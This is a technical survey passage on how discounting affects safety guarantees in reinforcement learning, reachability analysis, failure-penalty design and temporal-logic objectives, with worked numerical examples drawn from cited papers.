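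In their 2021 paper on control barrier-value functions, Choi and colleagues defined a function that puts a positive exponential weight on future margins, so its sign still identifies the safe states. The function also connects reachability with control barrier functions, which engineers use to limit how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe set. Choi and colleagues proved that their function satisfies a Hamilton-Jacobi inequality in continuous time. They did not supply a matching Bellman operator, as El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) note in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*.

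El-Hajj and colleagues derive such a value function for reaching a target. Each update covers a short interval of σ seconds and takes the better of the best discounted margin within the interval and γ = e^(−rate × σ) times the value at its end. They prove that the update is a contraction and that its only fixed point is also the solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality. Numerical versions converge to this solution as the simulation's time step shrinks. Li and colleagues had already achieved both a contraction and the exact set of states that can reach the target in discrete time in 2022, although El-Hajj and colleagues say that earlier work had achieved only one or the other. The new part is the link to the continuous-time inequality.

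Solanki and colleagues add up costs over time instead of taking the best or worst margin. The running cost is zero outside the target and negative inside it, and the controller minimises the discounted total. This total is negative exactly when the system can enter the target and zero otherwise, because a positive discount weight cannot turn a negative cost into zero. Standard reinforcement learning already works with sums like this. For an unsafe set, the same idea means setting the limit in a constrained decision process to zero, which rules out late failures as well as early ones. One drawback is that the total also depends on how long the system stays in the set. If the system crosses a corner of the set for a hundredth of a second at a cost rate of −1, it adds only −0.01 to the total, even before discounting.

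Solanki and colleagues compared learned values with a numerical solution on a standard benchmark. El-Hajj and colleagues used two problems: a double integrator (a point whose acceleration the controller sets) that must reach a target, and a car with limited steering that must avoid a disc. Each network trained for 200,000 steps. The learned values were close to the numerical solutions, and the edge of the car's safe set closely matched the undiscounted one.

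These tests are a weak check of whether the sign is exact. With the paper's settings, the car moves at 1 metre per second, can turn in a circle of 1 metre radius and must avoid a disc of 0.5 metres radius. Any unavoidable collision therefore happens within about a second, and at a discount rate of 1 per second at least 40 per cent of the margin remains. The double integrator can reach its target from every state, so there is no boundary to check. The paper also scales its target margin to at most 0.025. For a state three seconds from the target, discounting reduces this to about 0.001, so an error that looks small on a plot of the whole value function could easily reverse the sign.

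### When the margin is smaller than the error

If a state is T steps from its target and the margin on arrival is 1, its exact value is γ^T. If the learned value can be wrong by 0.01, its sign is unreliable once γ^T falls below 0.01, which happens after 458 steps at γ = 0.99. The table gives the longest arrival time for which the value still exceeds the error.

| Discount factor | Error of 0.1 | Error of 0.01 | Error of 0.001 |
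|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 44 steps | 89 steps | 134 steps |
| 0.99 | 229 steps | 458 steps | 687 steps |
| 0.999 | 2,301 steps | 4,602 steps | 6,904 steps |

A tenfold improvement in accuracy adds only 229 steps at γ = 0.99. The new equation is still a considerable improvement if the network is reasonably accurate, because with Hsu and colleagues' equation even a perfectly accurate value has the wrong sign from 69 steps onwards.

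With the new equation, however, learning errors can go in either direction. Suppose a robot stays safe with a margin of 1 but can never reach its target, and its target margin is always −1. The equation of Hsu and colleagues gives it a value of −1, so a learning error would have to exceed 1 to make the target look reachable. The new equation gives it a value of exactly 0, so any positive error is enough. The new equation classifies every state correctly, including the many good states that the older one rejects, but it loses the older equation's wide gap between bad states and zero.

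A designer who knows that the error is at most 0.01 can restore soundness by accepting only states with a learned value above 0.01. With a margin of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, acceptance is guaranteed only for states that arrive within 389 steps, because the true value must exceed 0.02, twice the maximum error, to ensure that the learned value exceeds 0.01.

This doesn't work for the avoid problem. Safe states have a true value of 0, so with an error of up to 0.01, their learned value is at most 0.01. A state that is doomed in the distant future has a true value just below 0, and its learned value can be almost as high. A threshold that excludes every doomed state therefore excludes all the safe ones too. The designer needs to know an upper bound on how long a doomed system can run before it fails, which the equation of Fisac and colleagues also requires.

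Li and colleagues (2022) guard against overestimates by subtracting a small constant p at each update, an idea from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data. They prove that this puts the value below the true value by at least p and at most p/(1−γ). With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the value in the ±1 example becomes 1.99γ^k − 1. This is negative from 69 steps onwards, so the subtraction brings back the cut-off that the new equation removed.

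The effect was milder in the three-cart reach-avoid test, which used γ = 0.99 and 1,000 starting states from each learned set.

| Penalty p | Runs that reached the target safely | Size of the learned set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 88.4% | 99.7% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 82.5% |

The networks trained for different lengths of time, so the penalty may not explain all the differences. Even with the largest penalty, about 9 per cent of the runs failed from states that the network had classified as able to succeed.

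### A smoother value at lower γ

Attenuation is a reason to raise γ, but a lower γ can make the value function easier to learn. Suppose two copies of a system start a small distance apart and receive the same controls and disturbances. The Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, L_f, is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between them. Over t steps, the distance can grow by a factor of up to L_f^t, and the difference between their margins can grow by a similar amount. Discounting multiplies that difference by γ^t, so the difference between their scores grows by at most a factor of (γL_f)^t.

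If γL_f is below 1, this factor never exceeds 1, and the value function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its slope is bounded, here by the steepest slope of the margin functions. If γL_f is above 1, the value may change abruptly between neighbouring states. Having γL_f below 1 is sufficient for Lipschitz continuity but not necessary.

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, illustrate this with the system

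x′ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d),

where the control u is between −1 and 1 and the disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5. The system must get below −1 without falling to −2. Against the worst disturbance, it can do this from any state between −2 and 0.5. At 0.5 the undiscounted value jumps from about 0.5 to −1.5. Here L_f is 1.01, so the discounted value is Lipschitz continuous for γ below 0.9901.

The jump disappears because discounting shrinks the value of states that take longer to reach the target. From x = 0.49, the system needs about 500 steps, and the value at γ = 0.99 is only about 0.002. As x approaches 0.5, the number of steps grows and the value falls toward 0, which is the value on the other side. The same shrinking that smooths the function and helps the network learn also makes the sign hardest to determine near the boundary of the set.

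The condition also limits the effective horizon, to at most about 100 steps for L_f = 1.01. Shorter time steps do not extend this limit in seconds, because L_f moves closer to 1 as the steps get shorter. In continuous time, El-Hajj and colleagues find that the discount rate must be at least the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. They also show that the value function remains continuous at any positive rate, though without a fixed limit on its slope.

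In Li and colleagues' (2024) experiments, the error in the Bellman equation fell quickly when γ met the condition. This probably overstates the benefit, because a lower γ also shrinks the values, and smaller values tend to have smaller errors. They found that a low γ made the learned set too small, while a high γ destabilised training. They chose 0.95 for both tasks, a drone race and overtaking on a highway. At 0.95, an error of 0.01 makes the sign unreliable after only 89 steps.

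### Certifying the learned controller afterwards

Li and colleagues (2024) do not rely on the learned value for their final guarantee. They use the same value function as in 2022 to train a controller, then check the controller with a model of the dynamics. The check covers a small ball of states around a chosen starting state and works as follows:

- Simulate the controller from the centre of the ball for up to N steps without disturbances, and record the controls and the states.
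- Calculate how far the real state could be from the simulated one at each step if the same controls are applied from anywhere in the ball, under any allowed disturbance.
- Subtract the largest change in each margin that this distance could cause.
- Certify the whole ball if the reduced target margin is positive at some step and the reduced safety margin is positive at every step up to then.

The certificate includes powers of γ, but they cannot change its sign. The discount factor affects the certified set only through the controller that training produces. A poor controller shrinks the certified set but does not make it unsound, as long as the model and the limits on the disturbance are right.

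The distance in the second step can grow quickly. Even without disturbances, a ball of radius 0.1 with L_f = 1.01 grows to a radius of 0.13 after 30 steps and about 14 after 500, so long tasks are hard to certify this way too. A tighter version of the check uses second-order cone programming, a form of convex optimisation, to find the worst margins over the states the system could reach. Both versions were fast enough to run ten times a second, with N = 15 for the drone and N = 30 for the highway.

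In the drone race, a small drone had to overtake another on the way to a gate without being able to predict the other's acceleration exactly. The table shows how often the learned controller succeeded in simulation with random disturbances.

| Starting states | Drone race | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Set given by the learned value | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| Set certified by cone programming | 100% | 100% |

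In about a ninth of the drone runs, either the learned value had the wrong sign or the controller did worse than that value predicted. The certificate removed these cases. On real drones, the controller succeeded from all 50 starting states sampled from the certified set. Li and colleagues excluded a few crashes that they attributed to low batteries or motion-capture failures. The model does not include such faults, so the certificate does not cover them.

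### Finite horizons without discounting

A designer who needs a guarantee for only K steps can do without a discount factor. The calculation starts at the last step, where the value is simply the current margin, and works backwards using

V(s, k) = min{ℓ(s), V′(k+1)}.

The method computes each step from the finished result for the step after it, so it doesn't need a contraction to converge. The margin also keeps its full size, so a state that fails with a margin of −1 after 500 steps has a value of −1. If the network adds an error of at most e at each step, the total error after K steps is at most K × e, because taking minimums and maximums does not magnify errors.

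Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) use this recursion with neural networks in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. They divide the horizon into windows and train a separate network for each, starting with the last. To find good controls, the algorithm tries the highest and lowest settings of each control and compares the values of the resulting states. They train a policy network to imitate the better choices. Before moving to an earlier window, the algorithm corrects the value with simulated runs, giving extra weight to states wrongly classified as safe, and then freezes the network.

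In one test, two cars had to pass each other in a narrow gap within 8 seconds, so one had to give way early. The new method succeeded in 99.7 per cent of runs, compared with 3.5 per cent for the reach-avoid method of Hsu and colleagues. In another test, a quadrotor had to fly through a gate. Of the states from which the controller failed, the new method classified 0.14 per cent as safe, compared with 68 per cent for ISAACS, a related reinforcement learning method. The comparison does not isolate the effect of discounting, because the methods also train their controllers differently.

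A statistical check then searched each learned safe set for a part with a violation rate of at most 1 per cent. For the new method, it found one covering 3.65 per cent of the quadrotor's states, but it found none for the alternatives. No controller could have kept the quadrotor safe from most of the other states, because gravity would pull it past its speed limit. In a simulated car race, the learned value served as a safety filter and prevented all collisions in 50 trials on familiar tracks and 50 on new ones. Without the filter, the same controller crashed in 56 per cent of trials on familiar tracks and 48 per cent on new ones.

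The main drawback is that the guarantee does not generally extend beyond the horizon of K steps. The reach-avoid version is still sound for longer missions, because reaching the target within K steps also counts when more time is allowed, but it misses routes that take longer than K steps. The avoid version counts a state as safe even if it fails at step K+1. The value also depends on the time left, so the networks need the time left as an input.

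Feng and colleagues also give up some generality by assuming that controls and disturbances enter the dynamics linearly and by considering only extreme control settings. In discrete time, the best control may lie between the extremes, so their method does not converge to the exact optimum. It also draws training states from the whole state space, which Feng and colleagues say scales poorly to complex tasks that involve contact, such as handling objects.

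## How large a penalty for failure must be

The most common way to discourage failure is to subtract a penalty p from the reward when the system fails and change nothing else. The agent still maximises a single discounted sum, so any standard algorithm works. Designers often choose p by trial and error. If p is too small, the agent may accept failure for the reward it collects first. Discounting makes this more likely, because a failure T steps away reduces the sum by only pγ^T.

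### Why a finite penalty is enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) works out how large the penalty p must be when the dynamics are deterministic. The viability kernel, or safe set, is the set of states from which failure can be avoided forever. The paper calls a value function safe if every policy that maximises it, when started in the kernel, stays there and earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

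Their main theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that a system fails within T steps once failure is unavoidable. Under these assumptions, a large enough finite penalty p makes the value function safe. If a policy leaves the viability kernel, the set of states from which failure can be avoided, a second policy can copy it up to that step and then switch to controls that stay inside. The two policies collect the same reward before the switch. Afterward, the second policy's reward has a fixed lower bound, while the first can collect only a bounded reward before it fails and receives the penalty, which has a weight of at least γ^T counted from the switch. Raising p lowers the first policy's total without limit, so above some threshold the second policy is better.

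Above that threshold, a larger penalty has no effect inside the kernel, because the best policy never incurs it there. It only lowers the values of states from which failure is unavoidable. In theory, a designer who is unsure of the threshold can therefore choose a larger penalty.

The growing gap also means that a large enough penalty gives every doomed state a lower value than every state in the kernel. Any cut-off between the two groups then recovers the kernel exactly from the value function. If there is no reward except the penalty, any positive penalty is large enough, because safe states have a value of 0 and doomed states have a negative value, as with discounted margins.

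### How the discount factor enters

Suppose that leaving the kernel earns 1 per step until failure T steps later, while staying earns nothing. Leaving is worth

1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) − pγ^T = (1−γ^T)/(1−γ) − pγ^T.

For this to be negative, the penalty must exceed

(γ^(−T) − 1) / (1−γ).

(The general formula in *Safe Value Functions* gives exactly 1 more, because it allows for a reward on the step of failure itself.)

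| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 | 19 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 10 |
| T = 100 | 376,000 | 173 | 105 | 100 |
| T = 500 | about 10²⁴ | 15,100 | 649 | 500 |

Without discounting, the penalty only has to cancel the 500 units that the agent earns before failing. At γ = 0.99, those earnings are worth 99 when the agent leaves, but discounting divides the penalty by 152.

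The delay T runs from the last moment at which the agent could have avoided the failure, not from the start of the episode. If a car crashes at step 10,000 but could have avoided the crash by braking as late as step 9,990, T is 10, and a penalty of 10.6 is enough at γ = 0.99. This small penalty works because an optimal policy makes the best choice at every state it reaches, including the one at step 9,990. A policy that is only nearly optimal from the start may still crash, because a crash at step 10,000 barely changes the discounted return measured there. For the same reason, a limit on the discounted cost from the start would not rule out this crash.

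Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a version for any range of rewards. They charge the penalty at every step after failure, and the equivalent single payment must exceed

[(r_max − r_min) × γ^(−T) − r_max] / (1−γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1, this is the formula above. If staying safe can mean a reward of −1 at every step forever, then r_min is −1, and the penalty threshold for T = 500 is about 30,300 at γ = 0.99, 2,300 at 0.999, and 11,000 at 0.9999. The threshold falls and then rises because a higher γ preserves more of the penalty but also gives more weight to the future negative rewards of staying safe. When those rewards never end, the required penalty grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

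### A robot on a shelf and a satellite

Massiani and colleagues illustrate both effects with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can rest without losing more. If it drives off the near edge, it earns 1 per unit of time while it falls, then breaks. In the paper, the far end is 5 units of time away and the fall lasts 1. The exact threshold depends on the discount rate as follows:

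| Discount rate | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4,405 |
| 5 | 59 |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 |
| 0 | 6 |

With no discounting, the penalty must exceed the 5 units lost on the way to the far end plus the 1 unit earned in the fall. Moderate discounting slightly lowers the minimum penalty because much of the loss comes late in the journey, but heavy discounting raises it enormously.

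Their other example is a simplified satellite with a small thruster, which fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. They computed its value function on a grid of 401 by 301 states at γ = 0.6, an effective horizon of only 2.5 steps. With a reward of 1 at the desired resting point and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because satellites that could no longer avoid failure could still collect the reward as they flew past. When they instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to be 136, because some safe manoeuvres then lost a lot of reward.

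The third reward function also made the kernel hard to identify. At a penalty of 136, the cut-off had to lie between −4.54 and −4.53, a gap that a grid calculation can resolve but a neural network might not.

### Very large penalties and learned values

The theorem applies to the exact value function, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for a learned one. A network shares parameters between states, so an error about doomed states can spread to safe ones. In the 500-step example with p = 20,000 and γ = 0.99, a state one step before failure has a value of about −19,800, while a state 500 steps before failure has a value of −32. The network has to distinguish −32 from 0 while fitting values in the tens of thousands. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, and warn that larger ones can cause poor exploration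 and numerical problems. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, adds that large penalty coefficients increase gradient variance and can make policies overly conservative.

Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithm, which learns a model of the dynamics, simulates short runs with it, and calculates the penalty from the formula, using the range of rewards seen so far. On four simulated robots, with γ = 0.99 and an assumed delay of 10 steps, it matched or beat the returns of several other safe learning methods with a fraction of their violations. Setting the penalty higher by hand substantially reduced violations during training, but the robots learned their tasks more slowly.

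The competing methods may have been at a disadvantage because their safety estimates used discount factors of 0.5 or 0.6. Thomas and colleagues chose these by tuning, from options no higher than 0.7. At 0.6, even a failure that is certain to happen in five steps gets a risk estimate of only 0.08, well below the thresholds of 0.2 to 0.4 that the methods used.

A larger penalty does not necessarily widen the safety margin either. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes agents trained to pass a pillar with a radius of 3 cm and then tested on wider ones. Raising the collision penalty from its default to 5 left the clearance at about 10 mm, no better than before. At a radius of 5.5 cm, only 1 of 10 training runs with the higher penalty still succeeded safely at least half the time, compared with 1 of 30 at the default. In theory, too, once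 the penalty is high enough to prevent failure, raising it further does not make the best policy keep a greater distance.

Random action choices can provide that reason. Soft actor-critic, a popular learning algorithm, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, scaled by a temperature α. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability of Future Actions* that the resulting policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. They prove that a large enough penalty makes unsafe actions as rare as the designer likes, and that above a finite threshold the policy's most likely action is always safe. Each extra unit of penalty lowers the value of leaving the kernel by about γ^T, so making that choice a tenth as likely requires raising the penalty by about 2.3α/γ^T. With T = 500 and α = 1, the increase is 350 at γ = 0.99 and 3.8 at γ = 0.999.

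The bonus creates a margin because fewer actions are safe near the edge of the kernel, so a safe policy must act less randomly there. In tests on a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot, policies trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances to their actions. The hopping robot also became slower, and sometimes learned to stand still.

### When the time to failure is unknown

To use the formula, a designer has to guess an upper limit on T, and a guess that is too high makes the penalty much larger than necessary. At γ = 0.99, raising the guess from 500 to 1,000 steps raises the penalty from 15,100 to 2.3 million.

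In some models, there is no limit on how long an unavoidable failure can take. An inverted pendulum, for example, can stay up for any length of time if it starts close enough to its balance point. Massiani and colleagues (2021) argue that this is a flaw of such models near the edge of the viability kernel, since real walking robots that are going to fall do so within a few steps. Their argument is persuasive for falls, but less so for failures that develop slowly, such as a leak or a draining battery.

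For slow failures, they recommend penalising the earliest recognisable sign that failure has become unavoidable. In the 500-step example with γ = 0.99, if the designer can detect a doomed state after 100 steps and ends the episode there with the penalty, the required penalty falls from 15,100 to 173. An aircraft, for example, could incur the penalty when it no longer has enough fuel to reach a runway, instead of when its tanks run dry. The designer can also reward safe states directly. If states in the kernel earn zero or more and states outside it earn zero or less, any positive penalty is enough.

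### Systems with randomness

When the next state is random, leaving the kernel may lead to failure only occasionally. Suppose it leads to failure after 500 steps with probability 0.01, and otherwise the agent earns a reward of 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed about 1.5 million. If the chance of failure can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty is large enough for every case. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models an AI agent that can ask a human for oversight, therefore assumes that every unsafe policy violates safety by at least some margin η, and sets a penalty proportional to 1/((1−γ)η).

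In many random systems, no policy is perfectly safe. Raising the penalty then makes the agent minimise the discounted probability of failure, which can favour the more dangerous choice. Suppose one action fails on the next step with probability 0.01 and is safe afterwards, while another is certain to fail after 500 steps. At γ = 0.99, their discounted failure probabilities are 0.0099 and 0.0066. If the rewards are equal, the agent prefers the action that is certain to fail, and a larger penalty strengthens that preference. The agent prefers the safer action only when γ is above about 0.991.

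Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics that has the same difficulty. It sets a limit on the risk of a safe action and assumes that any riskier action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their penalty formula works only if qγ^H exceeds the risk limit, but they note that q cannot exceed that limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty meets their condition. A wide gap in risk between the safe actions and the others could repair the argument.

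Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, avoid this problem by not discounting. They define a safe policy as one with the lowest achievable probability of failure, so the definition still applies when that probability is above zero. For tasks that are certain to end, their penalty is

(r_max − r_min) × D / C,

or −r_min if that is larger. D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish. C, the controllability, is based on the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely.

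On the factory floor from the first section, suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for every step except the one on which it arrives or falls. Careful driving takes 100 steps on average, and the two driving styles succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, so D is 100, C is 0.3 and the formula gives a penalty of 333. Comparing the two styles directly shows that careful driving is better at any penalty above 300. The formula's penalty is therefore large enough here, but it is not the exact threshold that Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim. In a large problem, two policies may differ only slightly in risk, which makes C very small and the penalty very large.

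Because D and C are hard to measure, Nangue Tasse and colleagues' algorithm bases the penalty on the difference between the highest and lowest values learned so far. In a random environment, the penalty keeps growing as the agent enters unsafe states and its lowest value estimate falls. In a grid world where a quarter of the actions were replaced by random ones, larger fixed penalties slowed learning and smaller ones led to more failures. The researchers also report that their algorithm was safer than two constraint-based algorithms on simulated navigation tasks.

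A penalty also works poorly for a designer who accepts a small risk. Massiani and colleagues (2021) give an example with γ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on the discounted risk. One action earns 1 and causes failure, while the other earns nothing and is safe. The best policy within that limit takes the dangerous action 10 per cent of the time. The agent always takes it if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so the agent has no reason to choose one that respects the limit.

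## Objectives written in temporal logic

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot in a nursery that must keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, notify an adult if the baby wakes, and never enter a danger zone. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express all of these requirements, whereas a single reach-avoid probability covers only one safe arrival. In 1977, Amir Pnueli introduced LTL for reasoning about computer programs. Its formulas combine statements about the current state with operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". Every infinite run either satisfies a formula or violates it, and the agent's objective is to maximise the probability of satisfying it.

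### From a formula to a set of accepting states

For example, the formula "always not A" means that the robot never enters A. "Always eventually B" means that at every moment the robot will visit B at some later point, so it visits B infinitely often.

Software can translate any LTL formula into a finite automaton that tracks the run's progress. Some of the automaton's states are accepting, and a run satisfies the formula if the automaton can visit accepting states infinitely often. For "always not A", the automaton stays in an accepting state until the robot enters A, then moves to a non-accepting state and stays there. For "always eventually B", it enters an accepting state each time the robot reaches B.

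Some formulas also require the agent to guess about the future. If the robot must eventually enter a yellow zone and stay there forever, its past cannot show whether it will stay. The automaton therefore includes a jump, and the agent chooses when to take it. After the jump, the automaton remains in an accepting state as long as the robot stays in the zone, but moves to the trap if the robot leaves for even one step.

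The agent learns on pairs of the robot's state and the automaton's state. On these pairs, every formula becomes the same task, which is to keep visiting accepting states forever. A policy that depends only on the current pair can achieve the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula.

### Why a fixed discount factor cannot be exact

A tiny change in a transition probability can drop the probability of satisfying "always not A" from 1 to 0, as with the machine in the first section that fails once in a million steps. With bounded rewards and a fixed γ below one, a discounted value changes only gradually, so it cannot reproduce that drop unless the designer chooses the rewards to fit the transition probabilities.

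The simplest translation gives a reward of 1 at every accepting state and discounts every step by γ, but the resulting values may not even rank the policies correctly. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example with two actions. The first leads with certainty to an accepting state that the agent then revisits every second step. The second leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a trap. The expected discounted total is 1/(1−γ²) for the first action and α/(1−γ) for the second.

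For α = 0.9, the agent prefers the risky action whenever γ exceeds about 0.11. The paper says this happens at any γ, but its own formula gives this threshold. Raising γ does not help. At γ = 0.99, the safe action scores about 50 and the risky one 90. The risky action scores higher because the scores depend on how often the agent visits accepting states, while the temporal logic objective requires only that the visits never stop.

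### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues remove the effect of visiting frequency by using two discount factors:

- At an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B, and the agent multiplies everything after that step by γ_B.
- At any other state, the reward is 0, and the agent multiplies everything after that step by γ, which is closer to one than γ_B.

Suppose first that γ = 1, so that only visits to accepting states cause discounting. The first visit gives a reward of 1 − γ_B, the second (1 − γ_B)γ_B, the third (1 − γ_B)γ_B², and so on. If the visits never stop, however far apart they are, the total is 1. If they stop after b visits, the total is 1 − γ_B^b, which falls to zero as γ_B approaches 1. The expected total therefore tends to the satisfaction probability.

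However, at γ = 1 the Bellman update is no longer a contraction, so Bozkurt and colleagues keep γ slightly below one. The time between visits then matters again. If n other steps separate each accepting visit from the next, the value at an accepting state satisfies V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B γ^n V, which gives

V = (1−γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γ^n) ≈ 1 / (1 + n(1−γ)/(1−γ_B)).

The true satisfaction probability is 1. V approaches 1 for every n only if the ratio (1−γ)/(1−γ_B) tends to zero, so γ must approach 1 faster than γ_B does. Setting 1 − γ equal to (1 − γ_B)² would achieve this. The table compares equal discount factors with the pair that Bozkurt and colleagues used in their tests.

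| Steps between accepting visits (n) | γ = γ_B = 0.99 | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.50 |

Their main theorem is that, under this limit condition, the value of every policy at every state tends to its satisfaction probability as γ approaches one. When γ is below one, the value can be too low because a successful run takes time to reach the states where it will keep collecting rewards, and γ discounts that time. The value can also be too high, since a run that eventually fails may collect rewards first.

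For a pure safety formula, any error makes the policy look safer than it is. Under "always not A", every step before failure is an accepting visit, so a run that fails after k steps scores 1 − γ_B^k. With γ_B = 0.99, a run that fails after 200 steps still scores 0.87. Raising γ to 0.99999 doesn't change this score, because only γ_B applies before the failure. The effective horizon for safety is therefore 100 steps, even though the horizon calculated from γ is 100,000.

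### When the worse policy wins

Suppose a robot must reach a dock and stay there without ever falling. A quick route succeeds with probability 0.90 after 5 steps, and a slow route succeeds with probability 0.99 after 200. Every step at the dock is accepting, so the value there is 1. No step on the way is accepting, so the quick route scores 0.90 × γ^5 and the slow route scores 0.99 × γ^200.

| Discount factor γ | Quick route | Slow route |
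|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.856 | 0.133 |
| 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.810 |
| 0.9995 | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| 0.9999 | 0.900 | 0.970 |

The agent chooses the quick route, which fails ten times as often, unless γ^195 exceeds 0.90/0.99. This requires γ above about 0.9995, an effective horizon of about 2,050 steps for a 200-step task. If the quick route succeeded with probability 0.98, the required horizon would be about 19,200 steps. The required γ approaches one as the two routes' success probabilities get closer.

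Bozkurt and colleagues prove that some threshold always exists in a finite problem, as it does for Blackwell-optimal policies. Let d be the smallest non-zero difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies at any state. If every policy's value is within d/2 of its satisfaction probability at every state, a policy with a lower satisfaction probability cannot have a higher value. With only the two routes, d at the start is 0.09, and this condition requires γ of about 0.9998, slightly higher than necessary.

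A designer cannot use the theorem alone to choose γ, because d depends on transition probabilities that the agent does not know. In this setting, it may not even know which transitions are possible. A designer who tries γ = 0.999 on the dock task gets a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and nothing in the learned values shows that a better policy exists.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on two small grids where the robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped sideways. In the first, it had to reach a safe resting place while avoiding certain cells. The shortest route from one corner entered a forbidden cell with probability 0.2, and after 100,000 episodes the learned policy took a longer route that was safe with probability one. The second, the nursery task, needed an automaton with 47 states, which gave 940 combined states. The robot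 also learned this task, moving between the baby, the charger and the adult as the formula required.

These results test the threshold only mildly, because each grid had only 20 cells and γ was 0.99999. At that setting, even a 100-step route to a resting place loses 0.1 per cent of its value.

### How much data is enough

No algorithm can have a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee for general LTL formulas, a result that Voloshin and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper by Yang, Littman and Carbin. A PAC guarantee gives an amount of experience that is enough to find a good policy, using only the size of the problem, the permitted error and the required confidence. Without one, a designer who tries to avoid choosing γ by learning a policy directly from data cannot calculate from those quantities alone how much data is enough.

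*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty using the example of a robot that must stay in a safe state forever. One of its two actions never leaves the safe state, and the other leaves it with a tiny probability δ at each step. Always taking the first action satisfies the formula with probability 1, while always taking the second satisfies it with probability 0. To tell them apart, the agent has to see the second action fail. If δ is one in a million, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 100,000 trials of the second action will show no failure. For any number of trials fixed in advance, a small enough δ makes the two actions look the same.

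If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least one in a million, about three million trials of an action without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the action cannot cause one. The impossibility result therefore does not apply to a learner with this kind of information. The result is also compatible with the theorem of Bozkurt and colleagues, which describes a limit without giving the amount of data needed to reach it.

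Discounting makes the problem learnable because the agent no longer has to tell the two actions apart. At a discount factor of 0.99, their scores differ by only about 0.0001, so either counts as nearly optimal.

### Discounting the logic itself

Alur and colleagues take this approach explicitly, discounting the formula's meaning by giving each temporal operator a factor λ below one. As in the 2003 logic of de Alfaro and colleagues, the score of "eventually p" is λ^n if p first holds at step n, and the score of "always p" is 1 − λ^n if p first fails at step n. The score of "p and q" is the smaller of the scores of p and q.

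A run that violates a safety requirement can get the same combined score as one that satisfies it. For the task "eventually reach the goal and always stay safe" with λ = 0.99, a robot that stays safe throughout and reaches the goal at step 69 scores 0.4998, the smaller of 0.4998 for reaching the goal and 1 for staying safe. A robot that first becomes unsafe at step 69, just as it reaches the goal, also scores 0.4998, because its safety score is 0.5002. Even the contradictory task "always p and eventually not p" can score almost 0.5 if the robot first breaks p at step 69.

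Alur and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists for every formula in this logic. Events after step T can change the score by at most λ^T, so the algorithm can ignore everything beyond a fixed horizon. For an error of 0.01 at λ = 0.99, that horizon is 459 steps. The construction stores the full history of labels up to that point, and with a single yes-or-no label there are up to 2^459 possible histories. These objectives are therefore learnable in principle, but the number of histories makes this algorithm impractical on a robot.

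A more practical version uses the same discount factor λ for every operator. Alur and colleagues show how to turn such a formula into a reward machine, a finite automaton that gives a reward at each step, so that the ordinary discounted return equals the formula's score. Any standard algorithm can then learn the policy. If the operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In one of their examples, the agent has to remember exactly how long it waited in its first state, because two parts of the formula are discounted at different rates.

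Another way to obtain PAC guarantees is to fix a time horizon and use a logic for finite runs. This removes discounting, but it also makes some different objectives equivalent. For example, on a finite run, "visit p again and again" and "eventually stay in p" both mean only that p holds at the last step.

### Discounting only the accepting visits

Voloshin and colleagues keep the original formula and simplify the two-factor method. Their "eventual discounting" pays 1 at each accepting visit, applies γ only at those visits, and leaves all other steps undiscounted. If a run makes N accepting visits in total, its return multiplied by 1−γ is

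1 − γ^N.

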